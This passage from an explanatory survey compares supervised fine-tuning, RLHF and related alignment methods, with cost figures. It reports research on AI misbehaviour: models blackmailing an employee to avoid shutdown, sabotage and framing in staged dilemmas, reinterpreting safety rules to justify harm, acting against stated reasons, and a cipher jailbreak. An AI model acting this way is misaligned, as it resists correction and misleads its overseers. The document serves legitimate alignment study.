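Suppose a model gives a certain bizarre answer once in 10,000 times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it ten points above every other answer. At β = 1, the optimal RLHF policy gives this answer 69% of the time. SFT would push its probability towards zero, because no demonstrator would ever give it.

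This claim covers only deliberate harm. A model trained on demonstrations can still do harm by mistake, particularly in situations that the demonstrations do not cover, and it will copy any bad habits its demonstrators have. The safety also comes from the same limit that advocates of RLHF complain about, since a model that never departs from its demonstrators will not surprise them with any plan, whether harmful or better than their own.

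Christiano doubts the larger conclusions that other writers on AI safety have drawn from this contrast, such as the claim that RLHF is more likely to produce deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. The usual evidence for this claim is an Anthropic study in which RLHF models said they did not want to be shut down. Christiano does not think this is a reasonable reading of the result. The same study found such answers in large models that had never been through RLHF.

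Christiano disputes a second claim, that a base model is safe because it only predicts text and that fine-tuning destroys this property. He says that almost all the changes people blame on RLHF already appear after SFT, and that he can't see what safety property is lost when a model predicts demonstrators instead of the internet. Developers who want useful work from a base model might prompt it to predict which action would bring about a certain result. He thinks that would be far more dangerous than predicting demonstrations recorded in a laboratory.

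His own, narrower concern is that training for high reward might select actions that take power away from people, if those actions are a good way to get the reward.

Roger Dearnaley, in *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, goes much further and argues that developers should stop using reinforcement learning for alignment. He describes reinforcement learning as a contest between a learner and a rater. The learner searches for any answer that the rater scores too highly, so the rater has to be reliable on every answer the learner might produce. If the learner is very capable, the rater would have to be much more intelligent than the learner, and nobody can build such a rater for the most advanced models.

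Supervised training has no such contest. Dearnaley argues that "the distribution you train on is the distribution you get". If 99% of the behaviour in the training data is good and 1% is bad, he expects a capable model to behave well about 99% of the time, and nothing in the training pushes it to seek out and expand the bad 1%. He prefers to put the examples of good behaviour into pretraining, but he makes the same case for fine-tuning.

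He accepts that 99% is not perfect, and suggests combining several models or several runs of one model, for instance by majority vote. If three models each judge correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

Dearnaley's claim holds only for situations like those in the training data, and he concedes that behaviour outside them may be unpredictable. One reader of his essay also pointed out that if the training data consists of answers people like, supervised training could teach flattery just as RLHF could. Raters' tastes would then shape the model through the dataset instead of through a reward model.

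Another reader objected that some abilities may require reinforcement learning. Nobody can demonstrate a business plan that no one has thought of yet, and developers already rely on automatic rewards to improve their models' mathematics. Dearnaley allows an exception for tasks like proof checking, where the rater may have no flaws to exploit. His argument is therefore strongest for teaching tone, judgement and values, where RLHF is most common and no program can check the results.

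### Practice without comparisons

Ross and colleagues' remedy for exposure bias is to have the expert correct the learner's own attempts, which would require a great deal of human work. Several newer methods also train the model on its own output, but they derive the reward or the correction from existing demonstrations.

Inverse reinforcement learning does this by learning a reward from the demonstrations. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, look for the reward under which the best policy, after paying the KL penalty, would be most likely to produce the demonstrated answers. They show that this is equivalent to a contest between a reward r and a policy π:

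max over r, min over π: E[(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))/β] + KL(π ‖ π_start)

where y is a demonstrated answer and ỹ is one that the model wrote. In practice, training alternates between two steps. The reward model learns to score demonstrations above the model's current answers, and then the model learns to write answers that score higher. As Zeng and colleagues point out, this closely resembles RLHF, except that the demonstration always counts as the winner and no rater is involved.

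Suppose the only demonstration in the earlier example, where the user thinks people use a tenth of their brains, is a correction. With enough training, SFT would raise the probability of correcting the user from 0.5 to 1. If the reward is limited to between 0 and 1 and β = 1, inverse reinforcement learning raises it only to 0.73, leaving 0.16 for agreement and 0.11 for refusal. Limiting the reward keeps the model from overreacting to a handful of examples. But agreement and refusal keep their original ratio of three to two, because we can't tell from a single demonstration which of them is worse.

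A reward learned across many prompts can pick up something about bad answers. Li and colleagues trained models on only the winning answers from a set of human comparisons. On new pairs, the SFT model gave the losing answer a higher probability than the winner, while the models trained by inverse reinforcement learning favoured the winner. The average score on a standard set of benchmarks rose only slightly, from 59.47% to 61.03%.

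A learned reward might also let a model surpass its demonstrators, as Sun and van der Schaar suggest in *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), because the model can keep increasing the reward past the level of the demonstrations. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) restrict the reward to a few features of the answer so that people can see what it rewards. They report improvements for both base models and models already trained with SFT.

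Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs no separate reward model. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) start with an SFT model and have it answer the prompts in its training set. They then train it with a loss like that of DPO, using the demonstration as the preferred response and the model's answer as the rejected one, and repeat the process with the improved model.

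In one of their examples, the prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. In the demonstration, the assistant says that it has no current data and that buses have historically been the most popular choice. The model's answer gives precise percentages for cars and public transport. Training on the pair directly lowers the probability of the model's answer, which SFT would not do.

SPIN raised the average benchmark score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 58.14 to 63.16, while further SFT on the same data left the score unchanged or lowered it. Models trained on an additional 62,000 comparisons had comparable scores. However, the demonstrations came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that ChatGPT generated. ChatGPT had been trained with RLHF, so SPIN may have recovered some of the effect of human comparisons from ChatGPT's outputs.

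Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN's training objective reaches its optimum only when the model's answers match the distribution of the demonstrations, so in theory SPIN can't surpass the demonstrators. SPIN also assumes that the demonstration is always better than the model's own answer. The Llama 2 team's check of 180 answers suggests that this assumption is often wrong once a model is good, and in those cases SPIN would train the model to avoid answers that were fine.

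Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, make this criticism of SPIN and propose a different source of reward. They carry out SFT first and then measure how much it changed the probability of each answer:

r(x, y) = log(π_SFT(y | x)/π_base(y | x))

The reward is positive for answers that SFT made more likely and negative for answers that it made less likely. The model then writes its own answers, and PPO trains it to increase this reward.

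This pushes the model further in the direction that SFT had already moved it. In the same example, a single SFT step left correction, agreement and refusal at 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. If the KL penalty is measured from the SFT model and has a weight of 1, the optimum under the new reward is 0.82, 0.10 and 0.09. One demonstration of a correction has therefore lowered agreement from 0.30 to 0.18 and then to 0.10.

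This reward works on any prompt, so developers can add new prompts without writing answers to them. With Mistral 7B as the base model, Zhang and colleagues report that training with this reward gave an average score of 32.43 across four kinds of test, compared with 29.96 for SFT and 28.29 for SPIN. Most of the gain was in conversation, where the model's win rate rose from 4.6% to 13.2%. After a correction for length, it rose only from 9.0% to 12.5%, so longer answers probably account for much of the gain in conversation. Accuracy in mathematics barely changed.

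On-policy distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's token probabilities instead of maximising a reward. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token at that point. Ross and colleagues proposed a similar method, with an expert instead of a teacher model.

The teacher normally has to be stronger than the student. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by using one model in both roles. The model gets the prompt and a demonstration when it acts as the teacher, but only the prompt when it acts as the student. If the student starts to agree that people use only a tenth of their brains, the teacher has the correction in its demonstration and can show how to recover in the next sentence.

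This method also has an implicit reward. It is the logarithm of how much more likely an answer becomes once the model has seen the demonstration:

r(x, y, c) = log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x)

where c is the demonstration. The approach depends on the model understanding the demonstration well enough to teach from it. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model in the study succeeded 42% of the time by itself and 100% of the time with a demonstration in view.

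One experiment used medical questions and a model that reasons at length before it answers. The demonstrations contained no such reasoning, so SFT taught the model to reason less, and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation on the same data raised accuracy to 43.7%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the teacher alone explained the gains. On the tool-use task, they trained the student to copy answers that the demonstration-aware teacher had written in advance. This worked better than ordinary SFT but not as well as having the teacher guide the student's own answers, so training on its own answers also helped the student. Small models benefit less from self-distillation because they are worse at learning from an example in the prompt. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model scored lower with self-distillation than with SFT, while a 14-billion-parameter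 model scored seven points higher.

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method for mathematics, in which the teacher receives the correct answer instead of a full demonstration.

### Where the two approaches meet

These methods blur the line between learning from demonstrations and RLHF. Zeng and colleagues treat both demonstrations and preference comparisons as records of human choice. A rater chooses between two answers, while a demonstrator in effect chooses one answer over every other possible answer. Their method learns a single reward from both kinds of data at once, instead of using separate SFT and RLHF stages.

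The safety argument for demonstrations does not apply to all of these methods. Christiano's reason applies to a model that copies its demonstrator, but a model that maximises a learned reward may again find answers that score higher than they should. Inverse reinforcement learning offers some protection, because the reward model keeps learning to score the assistant's latest answers below the demonstrations. Self-Rewarding PPO keeps its reward fixed, so if SFT made a bad kind of answer more likely, the next stage will make it even more likely.

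## The case for demonstrations that explain their reasons

Demonstrations and comparisons don't have to include the reason an answer is right. Without it, the model must infer the principle from many examples, and it may infer the wrong one. Some researchers therefore favour demonstrations in which the answer includes the reasons it is right.

Supporters of demonstrations that explain their reasons hope that a model that has learned why an answer is right will cope better with cases no example covers. They also hope that the people overseeing the model can read its reasons and catch a bad one before it leads to a bad action.

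Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, use cheese to illustrate the problem. Suppose the demonstrations show an assistant that prefers cream cheese to Brie. The model might be learning to favour cheap and widely available things, American things, or just cream cheese. These preferences fit the data equally well but lead to different opinions about art, transport and politics. One sentence of explanation in each demonstration would show which preference was intended.

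The training method is still SFT. If z is the reason and y is the answer that follows it, the loss splits into two parts:

−log π(z, y | x) = −log π(z | x) − log π(y | x, z)

The model learns to write the reason from the prompt, and the answer from the prompt and the reason. In the earlier example, where a user thinks people use only a tenth of their brains, the reason might be that a correction serves a mistaken user better than agreement. The same reason applies to a user who is wrong about vaccines or tax law, so learning to write it could help in those cases too.

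Because a model writes one token at a time, a reason can influence its answer only if the model writes the reason first, rather than adding it afterwards to justify a choice it has already made.

### From visible thoughts to deliberative alignment

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, set out to collect data of this kind in 2021. Its Visible Thoughts Project offered $200,000 in prizes for the first samples, and another $1 million for anyone who could produce them at scale. Writers were to compose long text adventures and record the narrator's thoughts next to each passage. MIRI hoped that a model trained on these adventures would also produce written thoughts that people could inspect.

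Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant, made a broader argument in its 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Developers can judge a system by its results or by the steps that produced them. Results come too late to help with a long-range forecast or a new public policy, and training on results alone rewards anything that looks good to the evaluator. If the system works in steps that people understand, they can check those steps right away.

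OpenAI later used a version of the idea in its commercial models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the safety training of o1 and related models, which write a chain of thought, a passage of working, before they answer. The training had four steps:

1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. This model received safety-related prompts together with the relevant parts of OpenAI's written safety policies. It wrote chains of thought that referred to the policies, followed by answers, and a reward model with access to the same policies filtered out the poor ones.
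3. OpenAI deleted the policies from the prompts and ran SFT on the remaining chains of thought and answers. To reproduce the reasoning, the model now had to recall the policies itself.
4. OpenAI then ran reinforcement learning on new answers, with rewards from the reward model that could see the policies.

In one sample, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution cipher and asks how to pay for an adult website so that the police can't trace the payment. The model decodes the message, works out that the cipher is meant to trick it, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

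Earlier methods such as RLHF and Constitutional AI used written policies only to decide which answers counted as good. OpenAI argues that a model then has to infer the policy from labelled examples, which takes a lot of data and leaves the model unreliable on borderline cases.

The researchers also ran an ablation to see what each stage contributes, leaving the safety data out of either the SFT stage or the reinforcement learning stage. Both resulting models did better than one with no safety training and worse than one trained on safety data in both stages. OpenAI interprets this to mean that SFT gives the model a strong tendency to reason about the policies, and that reinforcement learning then teaches it to use that reasoning more effectively.

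In OpenAI's tests, o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting attempts to trick it, and it refused fewer harmless requests. The other three models didn't routinely reason at length before answering, so some of o1's advantage may have come from the extra reasoning rather than from knowing the policies.

*Beyond SFT* (2025), an outside comparison on small open models, reports that reinforcement learning gave higher safety scores in nearly every category than SFT on STAR-1, a set of safety demonstrations. It also warns that safety SFT can damage a model's general reasoning, depending on the quality of the data.

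### Anthropic's staged dilemmas

The reasons in OpenAI's data mostly explained how a policy applied. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied more general ethical reasoning, after Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. In one dilemma, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. Some models used the affair to blackmail him.

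Most of Claude 4's training in good conduct was RLHF on ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the training had failed to cover situations like the blackmail dilemma, rather than accidentally encouraging blackmail. In those situations, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this explanation, the misbehaviour was more common when the dilemma gave the AI a name other than Claude.

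The researchers ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, using SFT because it let them try many datasets quickly. They measured how often the model took the harmful option, averaged over dilemmas about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Before the fine-tuning, Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time.

They first tried the obvious remedy, training on correct conduct in similar dilemmas. Claude wrote the dilemmas and the responses, and a model acting as judge kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved properly. Training on these 30 million tokens lowered the rate only to 15%. When they instead selected transcripts with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF, the result was even worse. They think this reward model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising proper conduct in such situations.

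For the next version, they gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the responses, then deleted those instructions before training. The best set of instructions told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The assistant still did the right thing in every transcript, but it spent more of each response discussing its ethical obligations. The rate fell to about 3%.

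| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 further | Tokens | Rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Correct conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Correct conduct with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The number of transcripts does not explain these differences, since datasets cut to exactly 8,000 transcripts gave similar results. But the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of giving reasons. In one transcript written without special instructions, the assistant still gives a brief reason for rejecting sabotage, saying it "would compromise my integrity". The special instructions also asked for openness and deference, so they may have changed what the assistant did as well as how it explained itself. Kutasov and colleagues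 do not report a cleaner test that keeps the actions fixed and swaps in irrelevant reasons.

The advice dataset in the last row produced the most surprising result. In this dataset, the user faces the dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice, has no tools and faces no threat itself. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the staff can.

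Claude declines to name a new threshold because it doesn't know the grid and because operators, executives and perhaps regulators should share the decision. It then suggests automating only minor, easily reversible responses, and asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers.

Three million tokens of such advice did as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas built to resemble the test. The advice also gave better results on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. The broader result matters because a model trained on near-copies of a test may learn only to pass it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the dilemmas that resembled the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

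Models wrote the advice data too. Claude drafted dilemmas based on sections of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. It then revised the dilemmas and wrote a first answer to each. Another instance of Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant section more closely.

Not revising the dilemmas raised the rate of harmful actions to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Not rewriting the answers raised it to 19%, not much better than the original 22%. The unrevised answers were also thoughtful advice from a capable model that had been encouraged to follow the constitution, and they presumably contained reasons of some kind. The difference evidently came from the quality of the answers, and giving reasons is only part of that quality.

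Kutasov and colleagues turned off extended thinking, Claude's hidden reasoning, for all these datasets, so the reasons were in the visible answer. OpenAI's SFT stage, by contrast, trained the chain of thought.

### Documents, stories and later reinforcement learning

If the model was falling back on what it had learned about AI from its training text, training it on better text about AI might help. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on generated documents that describe how the assistant thinks and behaves. They used models to write blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and stories in which an AI acts in line with it. The stories could include a character's inner monologue, which let them explain the reasons for an action without using a chat format.

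Training on 14 million tokens of stories alone reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail. Training on a large set of constitution documents combined with stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. About 12,000 of the stories showed characters handling criticism, setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these to other documents reduced harmful behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the stories' emphasis on psychological health mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked.

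They also rewrote each document as a chat in which a user asked about Claude's values and the assistant replied with the document's content. The chats taught the facts of the constitution less well than the documents did. This may be because models acquire most of their knowledge from documents, and because chats on an unfamiliar topic partly teach the assistant to make things up when asked about it.

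Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to give better answers to open questions about values and to blackmail less. This is some evidence against the concern that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. But the models were trained on different amounts and mixes of documents, so the correlation doesn't show that learning the constitution caused the better behaviour.

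Any gains would be of limited use if later reinforcement learning erased them. Kutasov and colleagues therefore prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model:

- One had only SFT on general chat and agentic data.
- One had constitution documents, then the same general SFT.
- One had constitution documents, then high-quality SFT on harmlessness.
- One had constitution documents, then high-quality SFT on questions about the model's own values and beliefs.

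Each version then went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The documents and better SFT data kept their advantage throughout, and combining them with reinforcement learning produced a better final model. The version without documents also improved during reinforcement learning, which is one reason Kutasov and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning caused the blackmail.

Reinforcement learning itself worked better with more varied settings. The basic settings contained little besides a harmful request. Kutasov and colleagues kept the requests but added descriptions of tools the model never needed and longer, more varied system prompts (the developer's instructions that precede a conversation). The model then improved faster on the staged dilemmas. The difference was small but statistically significant, even though the additions didn't explain any reasons. Some of the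 improvement from the advice data and stories may likewise come from the variety they added.

Kutasov and colleagues say their methods do not replace good reinforcement learning, and they don't expect them to stop a model from learning to hack its rewards in settings that encourage it. They tested mainly small and medium-sized Claude models, on a limited set of scenarios, with Anthropic's own tools. They cannot fully explain why documents worked better than chats, or why reinforcement learning improved recall of the constitution without improving answers to open questions about values. Anthropic has still used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which took none of the harmful actions in the staged dilemmas.

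### Teaching the principles first

Li and colleagues tested a similar idea on open models, so other researchers could repeat the work. Their method first trains a model on documents about its Model Spec, a description of intended behaviour much like Claude's constitution. These documents explain the reasons for the behaviour that the model then learns from demonstrations through SFT.

The cheese experiment used two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One was first trained on documents that attributed the cheese preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. Both were then trained on the same demonstrations about cheese. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

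They then turned to dilemmas like Anthropic's, in which a model handling a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to leak data or endanger an employee. The demonstrations were short conversations that included no such situations. One baseline used demonstrations with a chain of thought, as in the SFT stage of deliberative alignment.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, harmful actions | Qwen3-32B, harmful actions |
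|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with a chain of thought | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The baseline lacked deliberative alignment's reinforcement learning stage, so the results don't show that documents beat OpenAI's full method. The documents also added 41 million tokens of training, but with them the models needed only between a tenth and a sixtieth as much demonstration data to reach the same performance. With up to 80,000 demonstrations that included a chain of thought, Qwen3 did equally well without the documents. Both versions were close to zero by then, so a harder test might show a difference between them.

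In another experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether explanations are better than more detailed rules. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third added many subrules instead, making it about as long as the second. The explanations and the subrules both reduced harmful actions.

Explanations were better than subrules at preventing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5, policy misuse fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. This comparison is closer to a direct test of reasons than anything in *Teaching Claude Why*, because the subrules and explanations involved similar amounts of text and training.

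In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated both of these settings. The email agent result held up. In their own training runs on Qwen2.5, the rate was 6% with documents and 44% without. The cheese result was much less stable. Across six models and two values, they found a clear effect that required both the documents and the demonstrations in six of the twelve cases. Models trained on pro-American documents often became more pro-American whether or not they were then trained on the cheese demonstrations.

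Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model will handle cases no demonstration covers, which is the proposal's main promise. In an invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages under a charter with seven rules. The documents covered all seven, but the demonstrations used only five. On the other two, reading the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in a model with 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion. When they removed worked examples of those two rules from the documents, the remaining descriptions still helped, but less, and these models learned a rule reliably only when they saw it in use.

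OpenAI got even more discouraging results from training on documents. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of text about AIs that chose the right action and why they rejected the alternative. They trained another copy on text about AIs that chose the wrong action. Both copies then went through SFT and reinforcement learning for mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

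The copy trained on stories about well-behaved AIs and the copy trained on stories about misbehaving ones differed as expected on questions close to the stories. On more realistic conversations, both usually scored about the same, and at least as well as a model trained on neither set. On agentic tasks, all three were indistinguishable on average. If stories about misbehaving AIs help as much as stories about good ones, the reasons in the good stories can't explain much of the benefit. The researchers suggest that both sets may simply have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model.

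These documents described fictional AIs in general rather than the assistant's own principles, and no demonstrations of good conduct followed them. Either difference might explain why Anthropic got better results. Explanations are not the only way to get good conduct in unfamiliar situations, however. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits, and report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover.

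### What experts leave out

MIRI planned to pay people to write down their thoughts, but explanations by human experts can make poor training data. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that experts write solutions for human readers and skip steps those readers can fill in. A mathematician who writes "by symmetry" may be leaving out half a page of working. A model trained to copy the solution may learn to skip the working without being able to do it.

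This is a particular problem for models that rely on long and explicit working, as the earlier experiment on medical questions showed.

The proposed remedy, distribution aligned imitation learning, has a model expand each expert solution into detailed steps like those it would write itself. A contrastive training objective then focuses learning on the expert's insights and methods. With fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, this raised the share of problems that Qwen models solved at least once in 128 attempts by up to 31% and doubled the models' reasoning efficiency.

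Adding the missing steps to an expert's reasoning is a reasonable compromise in mathematics, because other people can check them. For a moral or professional judgement, nobody may be able to tell whether the added steps are the ones the expert took. Anthropic's datasets don't have these gaps because Claude wrote both the answers and the reasons, but the reasons come from a model's reading of the constitution, not from an expert's experience.

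### Whether the stated reason is the operative one

A model can also give an excellent reason and act on something else, and the SFT loss does not rule this out. Suppose every demonstration pairs a good reason with a good action, and two models both give the action a probability of 0.95 once the reason is in place. One would act differently if the reason were different, while the other chooses its action from the prompt alone. Both have a loss of 0.05 on the action, so training does not favour the model that acts on its reasons.

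Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* objects to OpenAI's method, suggesting that a smarter model might treat its scratchpad as one more behaviour to optimise. The essay describes the scratchpad as a layer between the model's reasoning and its actions, and draws a comparison with a history teacher who made pupils write a reflection on their own homework.

The clearest evidence comes from the trading world of Baines and colleagues. The 110-billion-parameter model first trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. It then trained on 8,192 demonstrations of assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

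Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the assignments, 2% of the total, with ones that put profit first. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and less often as the charter's choice cost more. In conversation, though, it still showed knowledge of the rules, and it endorsed the charter and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as the model that followed the rules. An overseer who relied on its stated reasons would therefore have missed the change.

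Reinforcement learning produced a similar split in a reasoning model. The model often used the charter in its chain of thought to narrow the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the most profitable crew anyway. Baines and colleagues can't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

The demonstrations in the 2% experiment were assignments a few words long, and the reasons appeared only in the documents. Demonstrations that state their own reasons might make a model's actions match its words more closely. In the email dilemmas with Qwen2.5, the demonstrations did include a chain of thought, and 2% of conflicting examples raised harmful actions from 6% to 31%. That is still a large effect, but a model trained on the same examples without the documents took harmful actions 65% of the time.

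In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small student models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) on demonstrations of safety reasoning from seven stronger teacher models. The students learned the teachers' style of reasoning but sometimes gave an unsafe answer after reasoning about safety. On many of the prompts where a student failed, more than half of its eight sampled answers were safe.

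The unsafe answers were closer to what the student would have written before the training. Pathmanathan and Huang measured this by comparing the student's internal state before and after training, and chose from eight answers the one where the two states differed most. This cut successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three safety benchmarks, and by 22% to 48% in models also trained with reinforcement learning. The training had added new reasoning without removing the old habits, at least in models of this size.

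Even when a reason does guide a model's behaviour, the result depends on the model's aims. *On deliberative alignment*, a critique of OpenAI's method, argues that the method helps a well-meaning model avoid mistakes within a set of written rules, but would only help a badly aligned model do the wrong thing more effectively. The policy misuse that Li and colleagues observed is a small example, since the models were reasoning about their safety rules when they justified breaking them.

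Anthropic's results are somewhat encouraging because its models' reasons and conduct improved together. Before the advice training, a model that chose blackmail would often call it "an ethical gray area" and cite its goal of serving American interests. Afterwards, a model in the same position considered five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company.

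But Kutasov and colleagues also found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The gap persisted after SFT on high-quality answers that fitted the constitution, and it remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

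## What each method costs

Post-training requires people's time, computing and engineering effort. SFT needs people who can write good answers, but the training is simple. RLHF needs only people's judgements, though usually many more of them, and adds a longer and more complicated training run.

### People's time

An expert who writes a demonstration has to do the whole task, while a rater only has to read the results and choose. On 220 of the professional tasks in OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which covers 44 occupations, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to grade an attempt. At the median US wages for their occupations, an answer costs $361 and a judgement costs $86. Both work out to roughly $50 an hour, though experienced specialists probably charge more.

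Chat answers are much quicker to judge. Evaluators took about 57 seconds per pair in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), but 419 seconds for long answers to hard prompts in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025). Chat answers may also be quick to write. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a simple human-written demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison, so a simple demonstration costs almost the same as a comparison.

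The time it takes to collect reasons depends on how people give them. When the evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* explained their judgements aloud afterwards, each explanation took about five minutes, five times as long as the judgement. Marking the good and bad passages in two long answers added only 36 seconds, because the annotators had already read both carefully.

Developers usually need fewer demonstrations than comparisons, because each demonstration contains much more information. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for about 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine answers and so gave 6 to 36 comparisons, for a total of between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels.

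Meta collected 1,418,091 preference comparisons for *Llama 2*, or about 51 for each of its 27,540 demonstrations. This ratio reflects how much of each Meta chose to buy, so it doesn't mean that 51 comparisons are worth one demonstration. Meta had a reason to keep collecting comparisons because its reward models were still improving as the data grew. Despite collecting so many comparisons, Meta credited reinforcement learning with "cost and time effectiveness".

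Human data can cost more than the computing that uses it. Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that the main data-labelling companies' revenue in 2024 was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training six leading models that year. The ratio is probably too high, since the revenue includes everything those companies sold, while the computing cost includes only final training runs.

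Another example is SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries. Its training used $360 of computing and 600 annotated examples. At an assumed $100 each, the examples would cost $60,000. Even at $10 each, they would cost about 17 times as much as the computing.

### Computing and memory

SFT trains a single model. RLHF with PPO can require four:

- the assistant, which training updates
- a frozen copy of the starting model, for calculating the KL penalty
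- the reward model
- a value model, which predicts the score an unfinished answer will get, so that PPO can tell whether the result was better than expected

The value model learns during the run, so PPO trains two models and keeps two frozen. Training a parameter takes much more memory than storing it. A common set-up uses about 16 bytes for each trained parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser's records. A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes. If every model has 8 billion parameters, the minimum memory is:

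| Method | Models trained | Models frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 0 | 128 GB |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 144 GB |
| RLHF with PPO | 2 | 2 | 288 GB |

These totals leave out the intermediate results that the models store while processing text. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory often limits fine-tuning more than raw computing speed does. Developers can reduce memory use by freezing the original parameters and training small added matrices called adapters, or by using smaller helper models. Ouyang and colleagues paired their 175-billion-parameter assistant with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, partly because training a larger one could be unstable.

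In RLHF, the model also has to generate the answers it learns from, one token at a time, and the chips are idle for much of that time while data arrives from memory. In SFT, the whole demonstration already exists, so the chips can process all its tokens in parallel.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an illustrative budget for RLHF on a 70-billion-parameter model. The run has 10,000 steps of 45 seconds each on 64 A100 chips, so it lasts 125 hours. Generating responses takes about 60% of that time. At $1.20 per chip-hour, a discount rate for capacity that the provider can take back, the run costs $9,600.

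For the largest InstructGPT model, RLHF took about twelve times as much computing as SFT, but the two together took less than 2% as much as pretraining GPT-3. SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, RLHF took 60, and pretraining took 3,640. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

Post-training now takes a larger share of training costs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days, including five for the final reinforcement learning runs. The team later continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, which adds about $226,000 at the same price. Automatic checks supplied much of the reward, so these figures are only a rough guide to the cost of RLHF.

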